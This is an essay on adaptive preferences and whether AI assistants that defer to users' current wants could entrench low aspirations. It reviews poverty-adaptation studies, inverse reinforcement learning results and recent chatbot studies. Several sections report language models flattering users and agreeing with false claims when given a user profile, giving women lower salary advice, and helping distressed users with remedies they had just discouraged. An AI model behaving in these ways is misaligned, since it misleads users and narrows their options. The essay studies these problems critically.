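Sen took the Calcutta health survey as a sign that lasting hardship leads people to accept their circumstances. If it does, people's satisfaction should drop when they become poor and then recover while they are still poor. Panel studies, which interview the same people year after year, can test this.

Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, ran the test on almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The economists counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for the size of the household, was below 60% of the national median. For person *i* in year *t*, they modelled satisfaction as

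*W*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β*C*ᵢₜ + θ*P*ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is the person's own usual level, γₜ is the effect of the year, *C* stands for circumstances such as marriage and employment, *P* measures poverty, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Because each person has her own αᵢ, the model compares her poor years with her other years, so the result isn't affected by some people being generally gloomier than others.

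Living just below the poverty line lowered satisfaction by 0.138 points, about as much as marriage raised it. At half the poverty line the loss was about 0.35 points, roughly the effect of a separation. To look for adaptation, the economists used 8,115 first spells of poverty to estimate the loss separately by how many years people had been poor, from less than one to five or more. The loss stayed at around 0.2 to 0.3 points throughout. It shrank only for women who had been poor for at least five years, and this was due to women who were 60 or older when they became poor, so widowhood may explain it. Using different poverty lines or leaving out people who escaped poverty quickly did not change the pattern.

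Other panel studies have found similar results. Dang, Abanokova and Lokshin (2020), in *Life Satisfaction, Subjective Wealth, and Adaptation to Vulnerability in the Russian Federation*, followed Russians who were vulnerable (roughly, at risk of poverty) from 2002 to 2017. They found no adaptation, and longer spells of vulnerability were associated with lower satisfaction. An earlier German study by Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2013) found that people who had once been poor were less satisfied even after escaping poverty. The evidence on income in general is more mixed. Some economists had used the German data to argue that people adapt completely to a change in income within four years, but Caspar Kaiser, in *People do Not Adapt*, found no such adaptation in German or British panels.

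These large studies make it hard to believe that people routinely become content with poverty. But they provide little evidence about Jayamma. Andrew Clark and colleagues had to observe people becoming poor to time their adaptation, so they left out everyone who was already poor on joining the panel. Someone who had been poor all her life would not have affected the estimates anyway, because the model would have included her low expectations in her usual level, αᵢ. Sen and Nussbaum worried most about people like her. Most poor people in Germany have also known a better standard of living, and they live among people who still have it.

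Satisfaction also differs from wanting, and an experiment in Latin American slums measured something closer to wants. TECHO, a charity that builds basic wooden houses of 18 square metres, gave them out by lottery in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. *Aspiration Adaptation in Resource-Constrained Environments* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2018) compared the winners with neighbours who had lost. Beforehand, only about 10% of household heads aspired to improve their housing. In slums where the houses had been up for 16 months on average, the losers were 56% more likely than the winners to hope for an upgrade. Where the houses had been up for 24 months, the difference had vanished, although the losers had not improved their homes and were no richer.

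The economists' explanation is that the losers first wanted to keep up with their neighbours, then gave up because they couldn't afford it. This is about as close as anyone has come to observing people's wants shrink to fit what is feasible. But the economists did not follow the same families from one stage to the next, and someone who tells an interviewer that she no longer aspires to a better house may only mean that she has stopped planning for one. On Baber's reading, she would still accept a better house if someone offered it to her.

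The studies suggest that deprived people often lower their aims but much less often become happy about it. If so, a personal assistant should be able to recognize adaptive preferences more easily than Sen's account implies, because a user who has given up on something but still minds not having it can say so.

### The disability paradox

Disabled people raise the opposite worry, that observers will see adaptation where there is none. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* recounts that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. It also cites earlier work in which more than 70% of stroke survivors, most of them with some remaining disability, rated their health as good or excellent. People without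 disabilities find such answers so surprising that researchers speak of a "disability paradox".

One explanation is that disabled people use the scale differently, so that "very good" means "very good for someone like me". *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a paper about severely brain-injured patients, reports that this happens in some self-reports but can't be the main reason for the gap. Healthy people seem to be responsible for much of the mistake. When they imagine a disability, they think about what would change, forget what would stay the same, and underestimate how well people adjust.

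The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to the claim that disabled people who say they are happy have talked themselves into liking a bad life. In a passage quoted in Jessica Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, she warns that misapplied talk of adaptive preferences "can simply entrench pre-existing biases". The reasoning becomes circular if an observer who already believes that blindness is a tragedy treats a blind woman's happiness as a symptom, because nothing she says can then count against the belief. Barnes defends the view that a disability makes a person different without in itself making her worse off. Replying to two critics of that view, Barnes (2016) adds that discussing a marginalized group is a special case where knowledge is concerned, and that the critics had failed to allow for this.

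According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being*, the assumption that disabled people are badly off has contributed to decisions to deny infants life-saving treatment and to health-care priorities that assign less value to disabled lives.

Barnes's objection rightly puts the burden of proof on those who doubt cheerful reports. People who became disabled as adults have lived both with and without a disability, which their doubters usually have not, so anyone who wants to discount their testimony needs a reason other than surprise at it. The objection does not show that every cheerful report is accurate, and nearly half of Albrecht and Devlieger's more seriously disabled respondents did not describe their quality of life as good. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, an Australian panel study, cites research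 in which some people's well-being declined for years after they became disabled.

Begon distinguishes two kinds of adaptive preference to try to keep the concept while preventing its misuse. A "well-being adaptive preference" forms through a faulty process, like the fox's, and so is a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it. A "justice adaptive preference" is a poor guide to what society owes the person, though it may be perfectly rational. Begon's example is a woman who chooses genital cutting because she can't marry without it and can't be economically secure without marrying. Even if her reasoning is sound, we shouldn't conclude from her choice that society owes her nothing better.

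Under this distinction, a wheelchair user who says she is happy and would refuse a cure may be entirely right about her own life. If she also says she doesn't mind that the station has no lift, that isn't evidence that the railway doesn't owe her one. An assistant can therefore believe that she is happy without concluding that the railway treats her fairly. Deciding what the railway owes her still requires a theory of justice.

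Begon also points out that reliability depends on how one asks. A person's choices and professed satisfaction may mislead even when her statements about what she *would* prefer in different circumstances do not. Begon therefore thinks it is a mistake to permanently classify people, or even preferences, as adaptive or not.

### Mistaking something else for adaptation

Khader, whose definition requires a conflict with basic flourishing, identifies three errors that outsiders make when they apply it.

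The first mistake is to treat a structural constraint as a psychological one. An observer sees a woman choose the best of a bad set of options and concludes that something is wrong with what she wants. An observer could easily make this mistake about Vasanti's years with her husband. When the constraint is structural, the remedy is to change the options, and trying to change the woman's attitudes would be useless or harmful.

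The second error Khader describes is overlooking trade-offs. Flourishing has several parts, and circumstances may force a person to give up some of one to protect another. Khader discusses a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband, at the risk of HIV, because refusing would anger him and she could lose her income and be in physical danger. Someone who looked only at her health would say that she cares too little about herself, when she is looking after herself as well as her situation allows.

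An observer may also fail to recognize flourishing in another culture or class because it takes an unfamiliar form. If a woman chooses to share a house with her husband's parents because she values the company and the help with her children, an adviser who grew up in a city might mistake her choice for submission.

An AI can make all of these errors, because it usually hears about one decision at a time, from one side, and knows little about the user's landlord, employer or relatives. How often it would be wrong depends heavily on how common adaptation is. Suppose that one in ten users who seem content with bad pay have adapted to it, and that an assistant correctly suspects 80% of them but also suspects 20% of the others. Among 1,000 such users, it would be right about 80 and wrong about 180, so more than two-thirds of its suspicions would be mistaken. If half of the users had adapted, it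 would be right about 400 and wrong about 100. The same assistant would be a nuisance in the first population and quite useful in the second, and David Clark's review gives no reason to assume that adaptation is as common as it is in the second.

Designers also can't simply train an AI to judge as ordinary people do. In a survey experiment, *Adaptive Preferences*, researchers asked members of the public about a story of a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought she had adaptive attitudes, and they tended to see those attitudes as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. Some also tended to blame her. Answers varied with the respondent's gender and politics, but not with the story's cultural setting.

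So the public appears less inclined than many philosophers to find a defect in such a woman, which fits Khader's view. But the respondents were interpreting a story, and agreement among them can't establish what a real woman in that position wants. An AI that learned from their judgments would learn their readiness to blame as well as their respect.

### Two workers who never ask for a raise

Even a careful observer can struggle to infer what people want from what they do, because different wants can produce the same conduct. Suppose two women, Mina and Clara, have the same job and neither asks for a raise. Mina has stopped wanting one, so it is worth 0 to her. Clara badly wants one, and it is worth 50 to her. On the same scale, losing her job would be worth -100 to Clara. Both women think a request has a 20% chance of success, and both find the conversation unpleasant, which is worth -1.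 Mina thinks asking is safe, but Clara thinks it carries a 30% risk of dismissal.

| | Value of asking today | Value of accepting a guaranteed raise |
|---|---|---|
| Mina | 0.2 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Clara | 0.2 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 − 1 = −21 | 50 − 1 = 49 |

Saying nothing is worth 0, so neither woman asks. An assistant that watches them for three years will see 36 months of silence from each. Both kinds of worker stay silent every month, so if the assistant started with even odds that a silent worker was like Mina or like Clara, it should still have even odds at the end, and more data of the same sort would not help.

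A different set of options would distinguish Clara from Mina. If the employer offers a guaranteed raise to anyone who sits through a short meeting, Clara accepts and Mina declines. Enoch's stricter sense of adaptation requires this comparison.

The test can mislead in two ways. If Mina valued the raise at 4, having once valued it at 50, she would keep quiet today (0.2 × 4 − 1 = −0.2) but accept the guaranteed offer (4 − 1 = 3). The test would miss that the value she places on the raise had fallen by more than nine-tenths. Tess values the raise at 50 but suspects, with 40% confidence, that the offer is a trick to find troublemakers and sack them. Accepting is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 − 1 = −11, so she declines and looks just like Mina. To interpret the result correctly, the assistant has to know what each woman believes about the offer.

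### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by two things. Her reward function *R* states how much she values each outcome, and her planner *p* is whatever turns those values into conduct, including her mistakes, fears and habits. Together they produce her policy π, a complete account of what she would do in every situation:

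*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees at most a person's behaviour, π, and wants to know her reward function, *R*. But for any reward function, some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. Clara's silence fits a perfectly rational worker who loves silence, one who hates silence and always does what she hates, and one who wants nothing and acts mechanically. These explanations imply contradictory things about what is good for her, and no observation can rule out any of them.

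Armstrong and Mindermann showed that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't work here. Any pair of planner and reward has to contain enough information to reproduce π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The absurd explanations are almost that simple, because each adds only one short instruction to π, such as "she values whatever she does". The explanation that people would recognize as correct must also specify which parts of her conduct come from fear and which from desire. It is therefore likely to be more complicated, in which case Occam's razor would favour the absurd explanations over it.

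The proof applies even to an observer who knows what Clara would do with every possible set of options, including the guaranteed raise. Mina and Clara behave differently when the offer comes, but inferring "she doesn't want it" from "she declined" requires an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that they can't come from observing behaviour.

Later work has examined how much an observer gains by making assumptions about how people choose. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch assumed that people choose better options more often, according to a known formula. They proved that watching someone pursue the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments then reveals those rewards, up to a constant, which supports varying the option set. But in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement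 Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that very mild errors in the assumed formula can produce very large errors in the inferred rewards. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah and colleagues tried to have a system learn people's biases from data instead. This did better than assuming the wrong bias, but the method's approximations lost more accuracy than it gained.

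We can still work out what other people want, and we do it daily by assuming that they are frightened by roughly what frightens us and mostly mean what they say. A language model has presumably absorbed many of the same assumptions from human writing. The theorem matters to designers because an assistant that claims only to follow the evidence of a user's behaviour has already assumed something about why she behaves as she does. The usual assumption is that she is fairly competent at pursuing what she values, and for someone with adapted wants, that is the assumption most likely to be wrong.

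### What long conversations could add

Speech is behaviour too, so in principle Armstrong and Mindermann's result also covers everything a user types. In practice, though, conversation provides evidence about what separates Mina from Clara. An assistant can ask what a user thinks would happen if she asked for a raise, and Clara will probably mention being fired. It can ask whether she would want the money if it came automatically. Her answer would express the kind of counterfactual preference that Begon thinks may be reliable when choices are not. It can also ask what she would lose by asking for the raise, and so avoid misreading a trade-off.

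A record covering several months would also show when a preference changed. Suppose a user complains about her pay in January, asks for a raise in March, is refused, and says in April that money has never mattered to her. Her April remark is no better a guide than the diner's remark about the fish, but someone who first met her in April could not know this. Burchardt proposes looking at the options a person had when she formed her goals as well as those she has now, which requires the same kind of history.

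Conversation helps much less with people who have never wanted the thing. Before the government programme, the women of Nussbaum's desert village would have had no earlier complaint for an assistant to remember. It could have asked whether they would like clean water piped to the village, and they might well have said yes. But they would have been partly guessing about a life they had never seen, and it is hard to tell whether someone who says yes to a leading question wants the thing or is being polite.

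Fear can also keep people from speaking openly in conversation. If Clara uses the assistant on a phone her employer pays for, she may tell it only what she would tell her employer. A woman whose husband reads her messages has even more reason to sound content. A human confidant can sometimes suggest a walk so they can talk privately, but an assistant may not know that anyone else is reading.

The assistant also affects the person it is trying to understand. If it asks Mina about her pay every week, she may begin to want a raise, either because the questions revived an old wish or because they created a new one. She would say the same thing in both cases. If it never mentions her pay and cheerfully helps her live on what she earns, it will be partly responsible for her continued silence.

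## What happens when an AI gives people what they now want?

Nobody would have to design an assistant to hold Mina back. Several ordinary features of personalized systems could together make her low expectations last.

Suppose a woman has only ever applied for jobs within walking distance because she had no other way to get to work. An assistant that learns from her choices will infer that she wants a job nearby. She rates suggestions highly when they suit her, and the developers train the assistant to get high ratings. The assistant also keeps a profile of her and uses it in later conversations. Then a new bus route puts better jobs across town within reach, but the assistant keeps listing nearby jobs because they fit the profile. She applies for them, which seems to confirm the profile, and she never finds out what the other jobs pay.

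*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) warns that an AI that recommends and persuades can become very good at satisfying wants that it helps to "induce, intensify, or narrow". People's choices are then weaker evidence of what is good for them, because the AI has influenced those choices. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how often this happens.

### A toy model of entrenchment

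A toy model with invented numbers shows how matching a person's wants could keep them low. Let *a* be a woman's aspiration on a scale from 0 to 10, and let *r* be the value of what she receives in a given month. Each month her aspiration moves by a fixed share, *k*, of the gap between the two:

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ + *k*(*r*ₜ − *a*ₜ)

Deprivation has lowered her aspiration to 3, but options worth up to 10 have just become available. A deferential assistant offers whatever matches her current aspiration, so the gap between *r* and *a* is zero and her aspiration stays at 3. The table compares this assistant with two others, assuming *k* is 0.2 and she accepts every offer.

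| Months passed | Assistant matches her aspiration | Assistant offers one point more | Assistant offers the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 9.9 |

If she rates each offer by how closely it fits what she wants, the matching assistant gets perfect ratings every month. The assistant that offers 10 misses by 7 points in the first month. A developer who compared the three assistants on user approval would choose the matching one, which leaves her at 3.

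In the model, an old profile can also be worse than none. Suppose a cousin finds her something worth 8 for one month, which raises her aspiration from 3 to 4. An assistant that tracks her closely will then offer 4, and she keeps the gain. An assistant that relies on a profile still recording a 3 will keep offering 3, and her aspiration will fall to 3.8 the next month and to about 3.1 after ten months.

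These results assume that people's aspirations depend only on what they receive, which is too simple. In the Latin American slums that Galiani and colleagues studied, families who got nothing hoped for more at first because their neighbours had new houses. A woman who has learned to expect 3 might also turn down an offer of 10 as unrealistic or not meant for her. And the assistant makes her worse off only if she would have done better without it. If nobody else was going to tell her about the better options, she would have stayed at 3 anyway.

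### Salary advice for people who have stated no preference

A personalized system has to start with some idea of what a user wants, which it may infer from her name. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent four language models 80,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. The candidates had the same qualifications, experience and occupations, and only their first names and pronouns indicated their gender. All four models recommended higher salaries for the men, by amounts ranging from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In an earlier round of 6,000 open-ended requests, in which users stated their gender, the difference averaged $2,408.

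The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate for. They ranked remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and stock options, relocation help and severance pay higher for men. When 500 American adults rated how strongly each item suggested a traditional breadwinner or a traditional caregiver, their ratings closely matched the models' priorities (a correlation of −0.71, where −1 would be a perfect match). Yet no candidate had mentioned children or said what they wanted.

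The models may have correctly predicted what women and men ask for on average, but Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average to someone who has revealed nothing about herself is still discrimination. They add that the averages partly reflect workplace norms and the care women expect to have to provide. They also cite research in which women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike once the long-term cost in pay was made clear. This fits Baber's suggestion that some apparent adaptation is really a lack of information.

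The experiment measured the advice, not what anyone did with it, so it is an inference that women who receive such advice ask for less or come to want less. But a woman who asks for a salary target would find it hard to notice the problem, because she doesn't see the figure the same model would have given a man.

### What users approve of

The outcome depends largely on which responses people rate highly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used other AI models to look for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, lead her to adopt value judgments that weren't her own, or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate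 or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Approval fell well below average when users showed signs of having actually acted against their values, for instance by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. But it stayed above average when users had taken on false beliefs, apparently because they hadn't noticed.

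So ratings seem to reflect a harm mainly when the user recognizes it. They may therefore not reveal entrenchment, since a woman whose wants have adapted may see nothing to regret. But the evidence is limited, because people choose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer.

The study also didn't test for adapted wants. By its definition, people are empowered if they see their situation accurately and judge and act by their own values, even in prison. An assistant that helped Jayamma stretch her wages would not have disempowered her in this sense if she understood her position and acted on what she valued. The study shows that people can approve of things that aren't in their interests, but it doesn't show that serving modest wants keeps them modest.

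It is also not entirely clear that training on people's preferences makes models too agreeable. Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will like and then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues had one such model choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts they had written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not change the rate of disempowering replies much.

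Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three large collections of human judgments for signs that people prefer to be agreed with. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

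They found a clearer effect when an AI judged the answers. They asked a model to write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and "user-centricity". The guide for user-centricity rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation", which is close to defining deference. They then trained versions of a small model on 20 such guides, and other versions on 20 guides that discouraged the same values. The models trained to show the values agreed when they shouldn't have in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the others. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage flattery, while values picked at random sometimes increased this kind of agreement and sometimes reduced it. The result shows how a well-meant instruction to respect users could make a model too agreeable, but not how often this happens in commercial systems.

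### What a remembered profile changes

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters a user who needed to hear something else. To find out whether personalization makes models more sycophantic, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented users. Each message contained a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to check, and invited the model to go along with it. They gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user.

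The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by as little as 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so extra text alone does not explain the increase. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

Even without a profile, the models gave in much more often to users who seemed closed to disagreement (34%) than to those who seemed open to it (14%). If the same is true of wants, they will push back less on a worker who firmly says money has never mattered to her than on one who wonders aloud whether she should earn more. But the first worker's firmness may be a sign that she has had to talk herself out of wanting more money.

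How a system stores its memories also seems to affect how sycophantic it is. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), models given notes extracted from earlier conversations were sycophantic 2.38 times as often on science questions, and 1.55 times as often on moral questions, as models given the conversations themselves. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked memory profiles to more agreement, but in one model, GPT 5.1, it found no such increase from information about the user.

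These findings apply only indirectly to adapted wants. If Mina says "I don't want a raise", she isn't making a factual error that a model could correct, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that models should respect genuine preferences. The findings apply more directly when a false belief supports the want. Suppose Mina wrongly says that women never get promoted at her firm. An assistant that knows she dislikes conflict may be more inclined to leave the mistake uncorrected, and her lack of interest in promotion will then rest partly on a false belief that the assistant could have corrected.

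Someone who favours deference can also object to sycophancy, because most people want to know the truth about their own prospects. On this view, an assistant that agrees with a user's mistakes serves her wants badly. This is a fair reply, but designers would have to make the assistant respond to her wants without also agreeing with her errors, and the same profile seems to make both more likely.

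### When a vulnerable user asks for the wrong remedy

In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) tested what models do when distress seems to be behind a request. In Lee's script, the user first says the day was so hard it felt like dying, then says everyone has treated them as past their prime since they turned thirty. In the last message, which has three versions, the user blames other people's contempt on not having a designer bag, not dating anyone famous, or being overweight, and asks how to fix it. Lee ran each version 100 times on each of three commercial models.

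Claude 4.6 told the user that the bag, the partner or the new body wouldn't solve the real problem in 93% of its answers, GPT 5.4 in 94% and Grok 4.1 in 96%. But GPT 5.4 also helped the user pursue it in 91% of its answers and Grok 4.1 in 99%, whereas Claude 4.6 never did. Grok, for instance, said that respect comes from quiet confidence and then listed its "Top Picks to Level Up". Lee calls it "adaptive capitulation" when a model agrees that the world is unkind, discourages the purchase and then helps with it anyway.

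So a model can express doubt about a want and serve it in the same answer. A user who has already decided may remember only the shopping list. Lee did not test how users respond, and the 900 sessions came from only three scripts, with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible. The user in the scripts also wants more than they have, which is nearly the reverse of Jayamma's situation.

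Lee counts practical help as a failure, which is debatable. A thirty-year-old who asks how to lose weight may have good reasons to do so. In the handbag version, Claude withheld all shopping information and asked roughly four questions per answer, sometimes as many as seven. Some users would find that caring, and others would feel interrogated. Lee accepts that restricting help reduces trust and autonomy, and proposes that an assistant help while adding one brief cue that points to another explanation of the distress.

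### Do lonely people come to prefer a substitute?

Loneliness is closer to the original worry, since people who lack friends might learn to want a chatbot instead. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". In addition, 237 people donated records of 4,664 chat sessions.

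People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to say they used chatbots for companionship. People who gave this reason reported lower well-being than other users, even after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and amount of chatbot use (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The link was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a great deal, but only when the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main reason for using chatbots. Heavier chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being in the survey. The researchers found no sign that companion chatbots made up for a lack of friends.

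The researchers acknowledge that, because they surveyed each person only once, they could not tell whether companion chatbots make people unhappy or unhappy people seek out companion chatbots. Stanford (2026), in a news item about the study, quotes one of the researchers, Diyi Yang, as saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", which is a stronger claim than a single survey can support. A year-long study, also observational, reported by Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, suggests that both may be true, with loneliness leading people to chatbots and chatbot use then making the loneliness worse.

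Zhang and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they would rather have a human friend. A man who talks to a chatbot every night, but would happily go out if someone invited him, is making the best of the options he has and has not adapted his preference in Enoch's sense. To find out whether people come to prefer a chatbot to a human friend, researchers have to ask them more than once which they prefer.

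*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to personal, open-ended or impersonal topics. Before and after, participants said whether they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Open-ended conversations had a smaller effect, and impersonal ones had almost none.

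This is the best evidence here that people's wants can move towards what an AI provides, which is an assumption of the toy model. It isn't yet evidence of adaptation to deprivation, because the participants weren't selected for being deprived and still had whatever friends they had before. Some may simply have learned that ChatGPT was a better listener than they expected, which is an ordinary reason to change one's mind. The participants also only reported a preference, and may not have acted on it.

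None of these studies tracked the aspirations of deprived people while they used a personal assistant, so the argument's central step, that serving a low want makes it last longer, is still an inference. To test it directly, researchers could give some low-paid workers an assistant that follows their stated wants, give others one that also mentions jobs outside their profile, and give a third group no assistant. A year later, they could ask all three groups what jobs they would accept if offered. The third group is needed to tell whether the assistant kept aspirations low or they would have stayed low anyway.

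### The case for deference

The risk of entrenchment has to be weighed against the risk of correcting people who were right. Users usually know things about their lives that an assistant doesn't. Clara, who stays silent about her pay because she fears dismissal, would be worse off by her own estimate if an assistant mistook her silence for acceptance and talked her into asking for more. An assistant could easily make this mistake, because adaptation and constraint are hard to tell apart from outside.

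Modest wants can also be reasonable. A carpenter may turn down a promotion because he likes working with wood and would hate managing people. A mother may prefer shorter hours to a larger salary because she wants to be home when her son gets back from school. Born and colleagues criticize the models but accept that an individual woman may well prefer any of the terms the models recommended to her. An assistant that treated more money or a grander job as an obvious improvement would be wrong about many contented people.

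The harm from such errors depends on how common adaptation is and on what the assistant does about it. In the earlier example, the assistant suspected adaptation in 260 of 1,000 contented workers, rightly in 80 cases and wrongly in 180. If each justified intervention does an amount of good *B* and each mistaken one does an amount of harm *H*, intervening is worthwhile only if 80*B* is greater than 180*H*, which means *B* must be more than 2.25 times *H*. If half the workers had adapted, the assistant would be right in 400 cases and wrong in 100, and *B* would only have to be more than a quarter of *H*. *H* is a few seconds of reading if the assistant just mentions the minimum wage, but it could be the loss of a job if the assistant keeps pressing someone to confront their employer.

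Scale makes this worse. An overbearing aunt may misjudge her niece, but other people's aunts will make different mistakes. One widely used model that promotes a mistaken idea of a good life would push millions of people in the same direction, and it would have enough information about each of them to do it persuasively.

Sharma and colleagues offer a more principled argument, that each person has to discover her values for herself, so an AI that substitutes its own judgments risks disempowering her "however well-intentioned" it may be. But in their data, many users asked the chatbot to tell them whether they were in the wrong or whether to leave a partner, and accepted the verdict. An assistant that gives such a user what she currently wants puts its judgment in place of hers.

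The argument from harmful errors is persuasive against forceful correction, but it can make deference look safer than it is. People whom an assistant wrongly corrects can complain or stop using it. People it wrongly leaves alone, like the woman in the toy model who is perfectly satisfied every month, may never learn that they had another option, so their losses won't show up in complaints or ratings.

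Deferring to a user also requires some evidence of what she wants. The case for deference is strong when she has said what she wants and can explain why, as the carpenter could. It is much weaker when the assistant has guessed from an old profile. An assistant that puts parental leave ahead of salary because of a user's first name is not deferring to her, since her name is not evidence of what she wants.

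## What standard would an AI need to correct people's wants, and who would set it?

An assistant needs only the facts to correct a user's factual mistake. If Mina believes that women never get promoted at her firm, a list of recent promotions can show otherwise. The assistant needs only her stated goal to tell her that she is going about it badly. But the carpenter who turned down a promotion made no factual error, and refusing suited his goals. If the assistant tells him he should have wanted the promotion, it must hold a view it can't have learned from him, namely that something else, perhaps money or advancement, would be better for him than the work he likes.

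A usable standard also has to specify how much of each good is enough, or which good matters more when a person can't have both. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV to keep her income and her safety, and a list that includes health, income and safety doesn't show that she chose badly. Somebody also has to write the standard. Philosophers worked on these problems for governments and aid agencies long before there were chatbots, and Nussbaum gave one of the most detailed answers.

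### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that she thinks every government should secure for every citizen, at least to some minimum level.

| Capability | What people should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Life | Live to the end of a life of normal length |
| Bodily health | Have good health, enough food and adequate shelter |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from assault (including at home) and make their own choices about sex and reproduction |
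| Senses, imagination and thought | Use their minds in an informed way, with an adequate education and freedom of speech and religion |
| Emotions | Love, grieve, and feel gratitude and justified anger |
| Practical reason | Form their own idea of a good life and think critically about how to plan it |
| Affiliation | Live with others and care about them, and have others treat them as equals |
| Other species | Live with concern for animals, plants and nature |
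| Play | Laugh, play and enjoy leisure |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, own property and seek work on equal terms |

Plenty of one capability does not make up for too little of another, so a government that holds free elections still owes people food. Nussbaum keeps her list general so that different societies can fill in the details, and she treats it as open to revision. The list includes justified anger, which Jayamma did not feel about her pay.

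Nussbaum starts from the intuitive idea of a life worthy of human dignity and asks what such a life must include. She checks the answers against judgments about particular cases and revises whichever seems less secure. She also says that years of discussion with people in different countries shaped her list of capabilities. People's desires play a supporting role in her justification. If people who gain a capability rarely want to give it up, as with the women of the desert village, that offers some confirmation of the list and suggests that a society built on it would be stable.

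The supporting evidence can become circular. Suppose 100 women discuss the entry on politics and ten reject it. If Nussbaum sets those ten aside because they formed their views under injustice, the other 90 agree unanimously, but only because her rule excluded everyone who disagreed. The desert village is better evidence because the women had lived both with and without the programme and could compare the two. Their experience is mainly evidence about health and petitioning the government, though, and offers little support for the entries on play or other species.

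Sen, who did as much as anyone to develop the idea of capabilities, declined to fix a list of them. In his 2004 essay *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, he objected to a single, final list drawn up by theorists without public discussion. He accepted lists made for a particular purpose, such as measuring poverty, and had drawn up such lists himself. He argued that what belongs on a list depends on its purpose and on the state of the world. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary schooling and basic health. Once the internet had spread, being able to communicate widely mattered much more. Public argument can also change what people value, and he thought that theorists who settled the list in advance would deny the public its proper democratic role.

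Sen's position is attractive for a country but hard for an assistant to apply, because public discussion is slow and the assistant has to answer Jayamma tonight. People who have learned to expect little may also take the smallest part in that discussion. Someone who never complained about her wages would not have put wages on the agenda. Sen could reply that discussion is how such people come to complain, and the example of the desert village supports him. But an official programme started the discussion there, and the officials already believed that dirty water was bad for the women.

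### Does the list tell people they are wrong about their own lives?

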